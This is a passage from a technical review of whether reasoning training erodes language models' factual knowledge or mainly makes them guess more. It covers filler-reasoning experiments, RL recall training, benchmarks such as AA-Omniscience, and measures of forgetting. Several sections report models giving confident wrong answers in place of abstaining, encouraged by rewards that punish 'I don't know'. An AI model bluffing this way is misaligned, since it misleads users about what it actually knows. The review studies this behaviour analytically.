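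Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both tests. If it had only made fairly likely answers a bit more likely, the scores without reasoning should have caught up as *k* grew. Instead, the gap often widened, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@*k*. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, of which there were few, did not appear to benefit more than the simple ones.

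Reasoning helps partly because of its length, regardless of its content. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens before the answer give it more computation. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole gain.

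For example, without reasoning, the model gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, even though the reasoning contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model could not run. The model also gave 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

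More filler isn't always better. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

With its own reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Meaningless text provided more than three quarters of the benefit of reasoning on a single attempt. The content of the reasoning matters more over many attempts, where meaningless text never matched the model's own reasoning.

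The useful content of a reasoning trace seems to be related facts. The researchers extracted the facts from each trace, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as context with reasoning turned off. This worked better than filler of the same length. Without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly named Birendra when its context listed the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when filler replaced the list.

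Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. The example also fits what Calderon and colleagues found about context. When the model lists nine kings as it reasons, it creates a helpful context, because the list resembles the kind of text in which it would have seen the tenth.

The risk is that the context may be false. The researchers used a search-enabled model to check the facts in every trace. On SimpleQA Verified, traces with only true facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

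Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which exaggerates the difference in accuracy between traces with and without false facts. The team therefore compared traces for the same question. Those with false facts still reached wrong answers more often, but this doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a poor search of the model's memory could produce both. In a simulation that kept only traces whose facts were all true, accuracy rose by about three points on each test.

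These experiments show that thinking helps a reasoning model recall facts, but they don't show how reasoning training changed the model's ability to answer directly. Suppose a model answered 28% of questions directly before the training, and afterwards answers 21% directly and 28% with thinking. The seven points gained by thinking would only make up for the seven lost in training. Comparing the trained model's results with thinking on and off would give the same difference if the model had never been able to answer more than 21% directly.

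*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* measured how reasoning models perform when they have to skip their reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. Here too, some of that drop may come from forcing the model to answer in an unfamiliar way.

That study also found that telling four reasoning models to "think step-by-step" raised their scores on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points. Three of the four did no better on mathematics with the same prompt, presumably because their training had already taught them to reason well about it. The effect is small, but it suggests that learning to reason about mathematics doesn't fully teach a model to use reasoning to recall facts.

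### Reasoning models against instruct models

Comparing reasoning models with instruct models from the same family better isolates the effect of training. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compares eight such pairs on PopQA, MedConceptsQA (a multiple-choice test on medical codes) and a small test on patent codes.

In ICD-9, a system for classifying diagnoses and medical procedures, code 57.95 means the replacement of a urinary catheter. When asked what the code means, DeepSeek-V3 answered directly and chose an option about pressure in the eye. The researchers then gave it a structured prompt telling it to recall the general category first and work down to the specific code. It recalled that category 57 covers bladder operations and answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the categories without being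 told to.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the pairs, with the instruct model first.

| Pair | Medical codes, direct | Medical codes, structured | PopQA, direct | PopQA, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 54.1 / 77.8 | 71.7 / 79.2 | 43.0 / 51.3 | 56.9 / 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off / on | 52.6 / 79.4 | 78.5 / 77.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 56.5 / 56.7 |
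| Kimi K2.5 | 69.9 / 90.5 | 87.5 / 91.1 | 50.7 / 59.7 | 64.9 / 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.8 / 40.0 | 40.6 / 42.1 | 20.5 / 23.7 | 26.2 / 26.2 |

The structured prompt cut R1's lead over V3 on medical codes from 23.7 points to 7.5, and it removed the lead on PopQA. The prompt contains no facts about the answer, so V3 must already have stored much of what it needed. Ruling out wrong options may explain some of the improvement on medical codes, but not the improvement on PopQA, which has no answer options.

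Zhang and colleagues use these results to argue that reasoning models are better at retrieving facts but don't store more of them. The results are also evidence against a large-scale loss of facts. With the structured prompt, none of the eight reasoning models scored below its instruct counterpart on PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. If reasoning training routinely erased rare facts, at least some of the reasoning models should have scored lower.

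The evidence has limits, which Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge. The pairs are released models whose training differs in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A model could also forget some facts and get better at recalling others while its total score stays about the same. The largest PopQA gap, 13.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B, is uncertain because the instruct model's score is 25.2% in the main results but 30.2% in the appendix. The appendix figure would reduce the gap to about 8 points.

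DeepSeek-V3.1 can answer with or without thinking. With thinking off, it scored almost the same as the older V3 on PopQA and slightly lower on medical codes. If learning to think had badly damaged direct recall, we would expect a larger drop. This suggests the opposite of the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but V3 and V3.1 also differ in more than their reasoning training.

Zhang and colleagues expected reasoning to help most when a model has to recall a long chain of facts. To test this, they gave V3 and R1 pairs of patent codes and asked for the narrowest category that contains both. They scored the recalled path from 0 to 1. V3 scored higher on the shortest paths (0.865 to R1's 0.725), but R1 scored higher once the two paths had four or more steps in total. Each length had only 20 questions, so the exact crossover point is uncertain.

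The team also looked inside the models. They fed 100 questions about medical codes, and 100 statements giving the answers, to the Qwen2.5-32B base model and three models trained from it. They then compared the activations layer by layer using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two sets of activations point in the same direction. The averages were:

| Model compared with the base | Questions | Statements |
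|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Distilled | 0.808 | 0.892 |

Because the questions changed more than the statements, Zhang and colleagues conclude that training altered how the models process questions and left the stored facts intact. This evidence is weak because the difference is only about 0.01 for the reasoning model and, more importantly, each statement already contains the answer. A model that had forgotten what code 87.15 means could still process the sentence "code 87.15 is contrast radiogram of sinus" much as before.

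The distilled model differed most from the base model and was also weak at recall. On medical codes, it scored 37.5% when answering directly, about the same as the instruct model (37.9%) and well below the reasoning model (48.2%). In 80% of the 40 wrong answers the researchers read, it wrote words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess. They argue that distillation taught the model to sound as if it was correcting itself but not to search.

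That could help explain why distilled models often do badly on closed-book tests, but it doesn't show that distillation removed any facts. On PopQA, the distilled model scored 33.2%, compared with 28.1% for its base model and 30.2% for the instruct model. The base model may have had trouble with the format, since it scored below chance on the medical questions. Even so, the distilled model doesn't appear to have lost a large part of its knowledge.

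### Training that never shows the answers

Zhang and colleagues also trained models themselves, which avoids the problem of mismatched pairs. They took 5,000 PopQA questions and counted how often each question's subject and answer appear close together in Dolma, a public collection of training text. They then ran Qwen3-8B-Instruct on the questions with the lowest and highest counts, and kept those it got wrong three times in a row.

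The training set had 731 questions whose subject and answer never appear together, and the test set had 208 whose subject and answer appear together more than 100 times. The training questions covered directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors. The test questions covered other relations, such as composers, parents and capital cities. The model therefore couldn't learn the test answers from the training questions.

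The team trained it in six ways. Three used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. Two used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only its own correct attempts.

| Training method | Correct out of 208 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 2 | 0.96% |
| Rejection sampling, attempts collected once | 5 | 2.40% |
| Rejection sampling, new attempts for each batch | 20 | 9.62% |
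| GRPO, attempts collected once | 7 | 3.37% |
| GRPO, new attempts every epoch | 16 | 7.69% |
| GRPO, new attempts before every update | 21 | 10.1% |

The model starts at 0% only because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. A model that answers a question correctly one time in five has a 51% chance of missing it three times in a row, so some answers would be right on a retest without any training. SFT, which used the same questions, serves as the control for this. It produced only two right answers on the test, so luck on a retest is unlikely to explain the 21 from GRPO.

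The results suggest that a model learns to recall better by repeatedly practising on its own latest attempts. GRPO and rejection sampling both did much better with fresh attempts than with old ones. Learning from wrong attempts as well, as GRPO does, made little difference, since GRPO beat rejection sampling by only one question when both used fresh attempts.

The experiment is small, and two details make it less clear-cut. The reward counted a response as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, so a model could have raised its reward by naming several candidates. The model may also have already known some of the facts in the training set, because Dolma only approximates the text that Qwen learned from. Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts, so the model must have known or guessed some of these answers. Guessing would be easiest for the 161 questions about genre.

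Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from much larger tests. In their experiment without chains of thought, the largest gains were on Natural Questions, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, OLMo-2-7B from 22.8% to 36.9% and Qwen2.5-7B from 21.4% to 34.1%. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also gained 15 points.

Learning what kind of answer the benchmark accepts could explain some of the gains. But SFT on the same training questions should teach that too, and it changed the scores by less than three points. The gains also carried over when the researchers trained on one set of questions and tested on another, except when SimpleQA was involved.

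The two studies disagree about whether a model needs to learn from its wrong attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that it does, because rejection sampling with fresh attempts did clearly worse than GRPO in their experiments. On Natural Questions, rejection sampling raised Llama's score to 36.7%, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. Yang and colleagues' result deserves more weight because Zhang and colleagues' test was too small to rule out a difference of four or five points.

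Yang and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per question before and after training to find out whether training added facts or only made existing ones easier to recall. The trained models often did as well with one or two tries as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed substantially as the number of tries approached 256. The original models could already produce many of the right answers, but did so rarely.

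For the Natural Questions items that each original model got wrong in its standard answer, the researchers also counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 random samples. The trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% of the time when it had appeared at least 65 times. Even when it had never appeared, the trained models got 6–13% right.

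A correct answer can easily be missing from 128 samples when the model is still able to produce it. If its probability is 1 in 200, the chance that it never appears is

$$(1 - 0.005)^{128} \approx 0.53$$

This also explains why the hardest training questions were so useful. Training on only the questions with no correct answers in 128 samples produced 83% of the full improvement, on average, compared with 31% for the easiest questions. Over many attempts at the hardest questions, the model produced a few right answers, which the training reinforced. It already answered the easiest questions correctly most of the time, so it had little left to learn from them.

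Pass@*k* can't prove that every recovered fact was in the weights, because a model that makes 256 plausible guesses will sometimes be right by luck. Training may also have improved the models' guesses. Still, the models had never trained on the facts in the test, so the improvement must have come from better use of what they had already learned.

The clear exception was SimpleQA. The original models got only 4–5% of its questions right, and training changed their scores by less than one point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of correct attempts to reward. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar result for training with a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on that test from 60.1% to 70.0%, but raised its SimpleQA score only from 3.5% to 4.1%. Models of this size may not have stored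 most of these facts. The evidence that training can help models recall facts they already store is therefore weakest for very obscure facts, which are also the most at risk if reasoning training does erode knowledge.

All of these training experiments rewarded the models for getting facts right. Ordinary RLVR mostly rewards mathematics and code, and its effect on factual scores has varied. Scores rose for DeepSeek-R1 and fell steeply for MiMo-7B.

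None of these studies ran an encoding test like the one in WikiProfile on a model like MiMo before and after its training. Such a test could show whether the facts behind the lost points are still in the weights.

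## The case that models guess more and do not know less

Another explanation for reasoning models' errors is that training changes what a model does when it is unsure. A model that used to answer "I don't know" now gives its best guess, so users see more false statements even though the model knows as much as before.

If reasoning training makes models guess more but not know less, wrong answers should increase mainly because models abstain less, and the share of right answers should hold steady or rise. Developers should also be able to make a model guess less without teaching it new facts.

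### o3 answered more questions and got more of them wrong

An early sign of this pattern came in April 2025, in the system card (a report on safety tests) for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI compared them with its older reasoning model o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The "right" and "wrong" percentages below are OpenAI's. The last column is 100% minus their sum, assuming both are percentages of all the questions.

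| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |

OpenAI doesn't state exactly what its accuracy and hallucination rates are percentages of. It describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but in that case the two rates should add up to about 100%, and o1's add up to only 63% on PersonQA. Perhaps accuracy is a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempted ones. If so, o1 left about 44% of PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 about 12%. If both rates are shares of all questions, o3 still abstained far less than o1.

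On the first reading, o3 attempted 29 more questions per 100 than o1 and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI likewise said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones, but added that the cause needed more research.

Even if o3 knew no more than o1, it could have got the 12 extra right answers by guessing on the questions that o1 declined, provided about 41% of those guesses were right. The SimpleQA results also fit this explanation, since o3 attempted nine more questions per 100 than o1 and got only two more right.

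OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor results to its size, because smaller models have less knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. The PersonQA figures suggest that knowledge was the main difference between o4-mini and o3, because the two models guessed about equally often. Of the questions that each model failed to get right, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 75% and o3 to 80%, compared with 30% for the older o1.

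These figures can't show what reasoning training does, because OpenAI trained all three models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. But in an older comparison, from the original SimpleQA results, the reasoning model o1-mini declined far more questions than the instruct model GPT-4o-mini. So learning to reason doesn't always make a model guess more, and the cause of more guessing must be something more specific about the training.

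### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

One possible reason models guess more is the way developers score answers. Suppose a model has narrowed down the designer of a clock tower to five equally likely names. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. More generally, if the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

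Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks reward guessing, and that post-training therefore teaches models to bluff like students on an exam. A developer who picks the model version with the best benchmark scores will tend to pick the one that guesses.

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward creates the same incentive during training. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the clock-tower question. One correctly names Varnholt, ten name someone else, and five admit ignorance. Under DeepSeek's formula, the right answer gets a weight of about +3.9, and each of the other 15 attempts gets about −0.26, whether it gives a wrong name or no name. If no attempt is right, every weight is zero. Over many questions, the model is sometimes rewarded for naming someone but never for admitting ignorance.

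Most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses mathematics and code, where a wrong attempt at a solvable problem does little harm and giving up early would stop the model from learning. The model may carry this habit of continuing to try over to factual questions, where extra effort often can't produce the answer.

The remedy that follows from this argument is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *λ* points. Then the expected score for answering is

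$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

and answering beats abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of half a point lowers the threshold to 33%, and a penalty of 3 points raises it to 75%. If four names are equally likely, the model is only 25% sure of each, so it should not guess under any of these penalties.

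We can also run the calculation backwards. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*), or 9 points for a threshold of 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model knows how cautious to be. (Another approach is to train models to state a calibrated confidence and let users set the threshold.)

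A penalty helps only if the model's confidence tends to be higher for right guesses than for wrong ones. A model that is 90% confident in every answer will answer every question under any of the first three rules. The incentive argument explains why a model would guess, but doesn't establish how much of a real model's guessing comes from its reward. Finding that out requires training a model and tracking its abstentions.

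### Abstention after reasoning training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song and colleagues (2025) built a set of mathematics problems that have no answer because the information given is insufficient or ambiguous. They measured how often models declined to answer these problems before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. The training could cut refusals by more than 80%, and the trained models gave confident answers instead.

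The team then repeated the training with unanswerable mathematics problems making up 10% of the data. This restored much of the models' willingness to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The models also became more willing to decline factual questions. This is probably the best evidence that guessing is a habit separate from knowledge, because the added problems contained no facts about people or places that could have helped the models recall answers.

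Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline across a wider range of questions in *AbstentionBench*. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and did so even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training covers most. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often but didn't solve the problem.

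Many of these questions, though, test whether a model notices that a problem can't be solved, rather than whether it can tell what it knows. A model can notice that a problem leaves out a necessary number by reading carefully. A question about an obscure painter's birthday does have an answer, so the model has to judge whether it remembers the date. A model could be bad at the first task because it has learned that every problem in its training has a solution, and still be good at the second. The transfer to factual questions that Song and colleagues saw suggests that the two abilities overlap, but a test of the second has to use questions that have answers.

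### Scoring knowledge and guessing separately

The most widely used test of that kind comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in law, health, software engineering and other professional fields. The models had no documents or tools. The prompt told them to admit when they didn't know an answer, since that was better than getting it wrong.

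A second model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. If the numbers of these are *C*, *P*, *W* and *A*, the three main scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+P+W+A}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{P+W+A}$$

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{C-W}{C+P+W+A}$$

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission of ignorance. A model can therefore make few errors and still have a high rate. If it gets 95% of the questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest, its rate is 100%. OpenAI's PersonQA rates seem to count all questions, so comparing them directly with these rates could mislead.

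The index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. But the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. It describes declining to answer as "better than getting it wrong", without specifying how sure a model should be before it answers. Some of the variation between models may come from how they interpret that instruction.

The table shows four models from the first round of results, in November 2025. The two scores come from Jackson and colleagues and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from those scores. All figures are percentages.

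| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 81 | 49 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 | 22 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 | 62 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku got less than half as many right as either, but made the fewest errors because it often declined to answer. Accuracy alone would rank GPT-5 and Grok 4 equal and Haiku far behind.

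Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that refused every question would have come fourth. These results exaggerate how often models are wrong in ordinary use, because Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models from several companies and kept the set hard enough to challenge them.

The results for open models also suggest that knowledge and guessing depend on different things. Accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but hallucination rates didn't consistently fall. Llama 3.1 405B, an instruct model, had a hallucination rate of 51% and scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2, including the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking. This is consistent with the idea that reasoning training encourages guessing, but the models come from different companies and differ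 in far more than reasoning.

Comparing one model at different reasoning settings avoids that problem. GPT-5 at its minimal setting still ranked in the top ten for accuracy, and Jackson and colleagues singled it out for its high hallucination rate. So GPT-5 guesses a lot whether it reasons at length or very little. But both settings use the same weights, so any change training made to the model's willingness to guess would affect both.

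Accuracy and hallucination rate aren't completely independent. Guessing raises a model's accuracy because some guesses are right by luck, and declining to answer can lower it by leaving out facts the model knows. We can therefore learn little from a low hallucination rate unless we also know how accuracy changed.

### Fewer guesses at the same accuracy

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, had a hallucination rate of 50%, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026). Its accuracy was 53%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 41 per 100 questions to 24, which accounts for nearly all of the model's 17-point gain on the index.

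The unchanged accuracy matters as much as the drop in errors. If the new model had removed 43% of its wrong answers by declining more questions at random, it would have lost 43% of its right answers too, and its accuracy would have fallen from 53% to about 30%. Instead, it mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong, so it must have had some way of telling which those were.

Gemini 3 Pro may have had the same ability without using it, or Google may have trained it into the newer model. The newer model may also have learned more facts, which would make up for the right answers it lost by declining to answer. We can't tell from the scores which of these happened, but they do show that two reasoning models can score about equally on knowledge and differ greatly in how often they guess.

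OpenAI made a similar change later in the year. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% at its highest reasoning setting. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51%, and its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported in September. Because accuracy rose, the drop in errors can't have come only from the model declining to answer questions it could have answered correctly.

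The public penalty for wrong answers may have led to less guessing, but it was not enough by itself. Artificial Analysis introduced the penalty in November 2025, and within a year Google and OpenAI had both released models that guessed much less. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination, so a wild guess can lower a model's ranking. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the benchmark did and still guessed almost every time.

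Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions with a set of 3,000, dropping those that had become too easy for the strongest models by October 2026. It had already switched to a different grading model in August. Scores on the new version aren't comparable with older ones.

At the start of November 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed different leaders for knowledge and for restraint:

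- Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.
- Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.
- Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (the new name for the index), at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

Fable's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 mean that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, so its hallucination rate was around 69%. Carbon's numbers imply that it answered about 59% correctly and under 5% wrongly, and that it declined or gave a partial answer on more than a third.

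Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is more useful if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is more useful otherwise.

Argon shows how hard it is to infer knowledge from such scores. Its hallucination rate is tiny, but it isn't among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. It may know fewer facts than Carbon, or it may know as many and decline to answer unless it is nearly certain. Finding out would require making it answer every question.

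These recent models all had extensive reasoning training, yet their hallucination rates range from 4% to about 69%. Such a wide range suggests that reasoning training doesn't inevitably make models guess. The more likely cause is a reward that counts "I don't know" as a failure, which developers can change while still training models to reason.

### Losses that guessing cannot explain

More guessing can explain a rise in false answers but not a fall in accuracy. A model that guesses instead of saying "I don't know" will sometimes be right, so the share of questions it gets right can only stay the same or go up. When MiMo-7B lost two thirds of its TriviaQA score after RLVR, it failed questions it had previously answered correctly, and guessing on questions it used to decline could not have caused that.

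In both of the 2025 experiments, models abstained less after reasoning training, which should have raised their accuracy. If the distilled models also guessed more, a few lucky answers would have hidden part of whatever they forgot, and their true losses would be larger than the drop in their SimpleQA scores. If they instead became more cautious, that might explain some of the drop.

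## How much is forgotten, and in which subjects, once the tests are corrected

Faulty measurement might explain why some models answer fewer factual questions correctly after reasoning training, though guessing can't. Losses and gains can cancel out in an average score, and multiple-choice tests count lucky guesses as knowledge. A test may also mark a right answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form. If models lose facts during reasoning training, the losses should remain after researchers correct for these problems, and they should be largest in factual subjects. Much of the apparent loss should disappear if the facts are still in the weights.

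Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, made the broadest attempt at such corrections. They compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they were trained from, on close to 100 subtests. (The main text counts 12 benchmarks. The appendix lists 18, six of which are sets of mathematics problems.)

### Comparing answers question by question

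A model that scores 70% both before and after training may have kept every answer, or it may have lost 20 answers in every 100 and gained 20 others. Harmon and colleagues argue that such gains don't make up for the losses, because knowing one US president is no substitute for having forgotten another. They therefore follow each question separately. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over *N* questions, forgetting (*F*) and backward transfer (*BT*) are

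$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^{\text{pre}}\,(1-a_i^{\text{post}}) \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-a_i^{\text{pre}})\,a_i^{\text{post}}$$

The change in accuracy is *BT* − *F*.

Lucky guesses inflate both numbers. If two models know nothing and pick at random between two options, the first will be right and the second wrong on 25% of the questions, which will be counted as forgetting.

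To correct for this, the researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. With four options, it then guesses right once for every three wrong guesses. So if its accuracy is $\bar a$, the share of questions it gets right by luck is $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$. The correction multiplies that share by the error rate after training and subtracts the result:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

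Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly before training and 70 after it, and gains no new right answers. Raw forgetting is 10%. The 20 wrong answers before training imply that about 6.7 of the right ones were lucky guesses. The model gets 30% of the questions wrong after training, and 30% of 6.7 is 2, so corrected forgetting is 10% minus 2%, or 8%. The paper gives "about 6%", both in the version Harmon and colleagues posted in October 2025 and in the one published at ICLR in 2026. This looks like a slip in the illustration. The formula is the same in both versions.

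The correction is probably too small, though. It uses the error rate on all questions, which is low if the model knows most of the answers. But lucky guesses happen on questions the model doesn't know, where a second guess would be wrong three times in four. On a retest, an unchanged model that scores 80% would lose about 5 lucky answers per 100 questions and gain 5 others. The correction would subtract only 1.3 of the 5 lost, so the model would seem to have forgotten the answers to 3.7% of the questions.

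Real models often repeat their guesses, which makes the error smaller. INTELLECT-2's developers trained it further from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and seem to have changed it very little, so its 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer give a rough idea of the error's size. As another check, Harmon and colleagues counted only questions on which two runs of each model agreed and found much the same pattern across models and subjects.

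### How much each kind of training costs

The table gives corrected results for some of the pairs, as percentages of all questions. "Known before" is the starting model's accuracy with lucky guesses removed.

| Training | Model | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on one subject | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
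| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.1 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 50.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, little data | s1.1-7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
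| | s1.1-32B | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruct model, much data | OpenThinker2-32B | 74.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| | OpenThinker3-7B | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| | Nemotron code reasoning, 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10% and high if it is above 20%. By that standard, most of these models had low forgetting. Most reasoning models also gained more than they lost. Reasoning training caused no more forgetting than ordinary instruction tuning from the same base model. Llama-3.1-8B forgot 10.8% when its developer turned it into an instruct model and 9.3% when DeepSeek turned it into a reasoning model.

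"Low" understates some of these losses, because the percentages are shares of all questions, including those the starting model couldn't answer. Before distillation, the Llama model knew the answers to 54.5% of the questions, so losing 9.3% of all questions means losing about 17% of what it knew. QwQ-32B lost about 7% of what its starting model knew.

Larger models forgot less. In the s1.1 family, whose three models were trained to reason on a small set of examples, the 7-billion-parameter model forgot 7.7%, the 14-billion model 5.3% and the 32-billion model 3.9%, even though the larger ones had more factual knowledge to lose.

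Models trained on a narrow range of subjects forgot the most. OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on mathematics, forgot 28.8%. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, mostly forgot much less. Harmon and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data matters more than its quantity, and they found no consistent difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. But these are released models that also differ in size, starting point and data quality, so the comparison can only suggest a cause.

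The team also tried to undo forgetting by merging, which means averaging a model's weights with those of its starting checkpoint, but this didn't work reliably. After merging, OpenThinker3-7B often repeated words or numbers without ever reaching an answer. Training had changed its weights by about 20%, measured against the size of the starting weights, so the two sets may have been too different to average. The first OpenThinker-7B had changed by only 1.8%, and merging improved it slightly. Yet that model had forgotten 12.6%, more than OpenThinker3, so here too a bigger change in the weights didn't mean more forgetting.

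### Which subjects suffer

The paper reports the most forgetting in "Culture" and "Knowledge", which seems to support the erosion argument. These are the corrected percentages for the four main reasoning models trained from base models.

| Subject group | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 15.7 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 29.0 |
| Knowledge | 13.2 | 15.3 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
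| Language | 7.9 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| Common sense | 3.2 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Liberal arts | 3.1 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| Science and technology | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Mathematics (multiple choice) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

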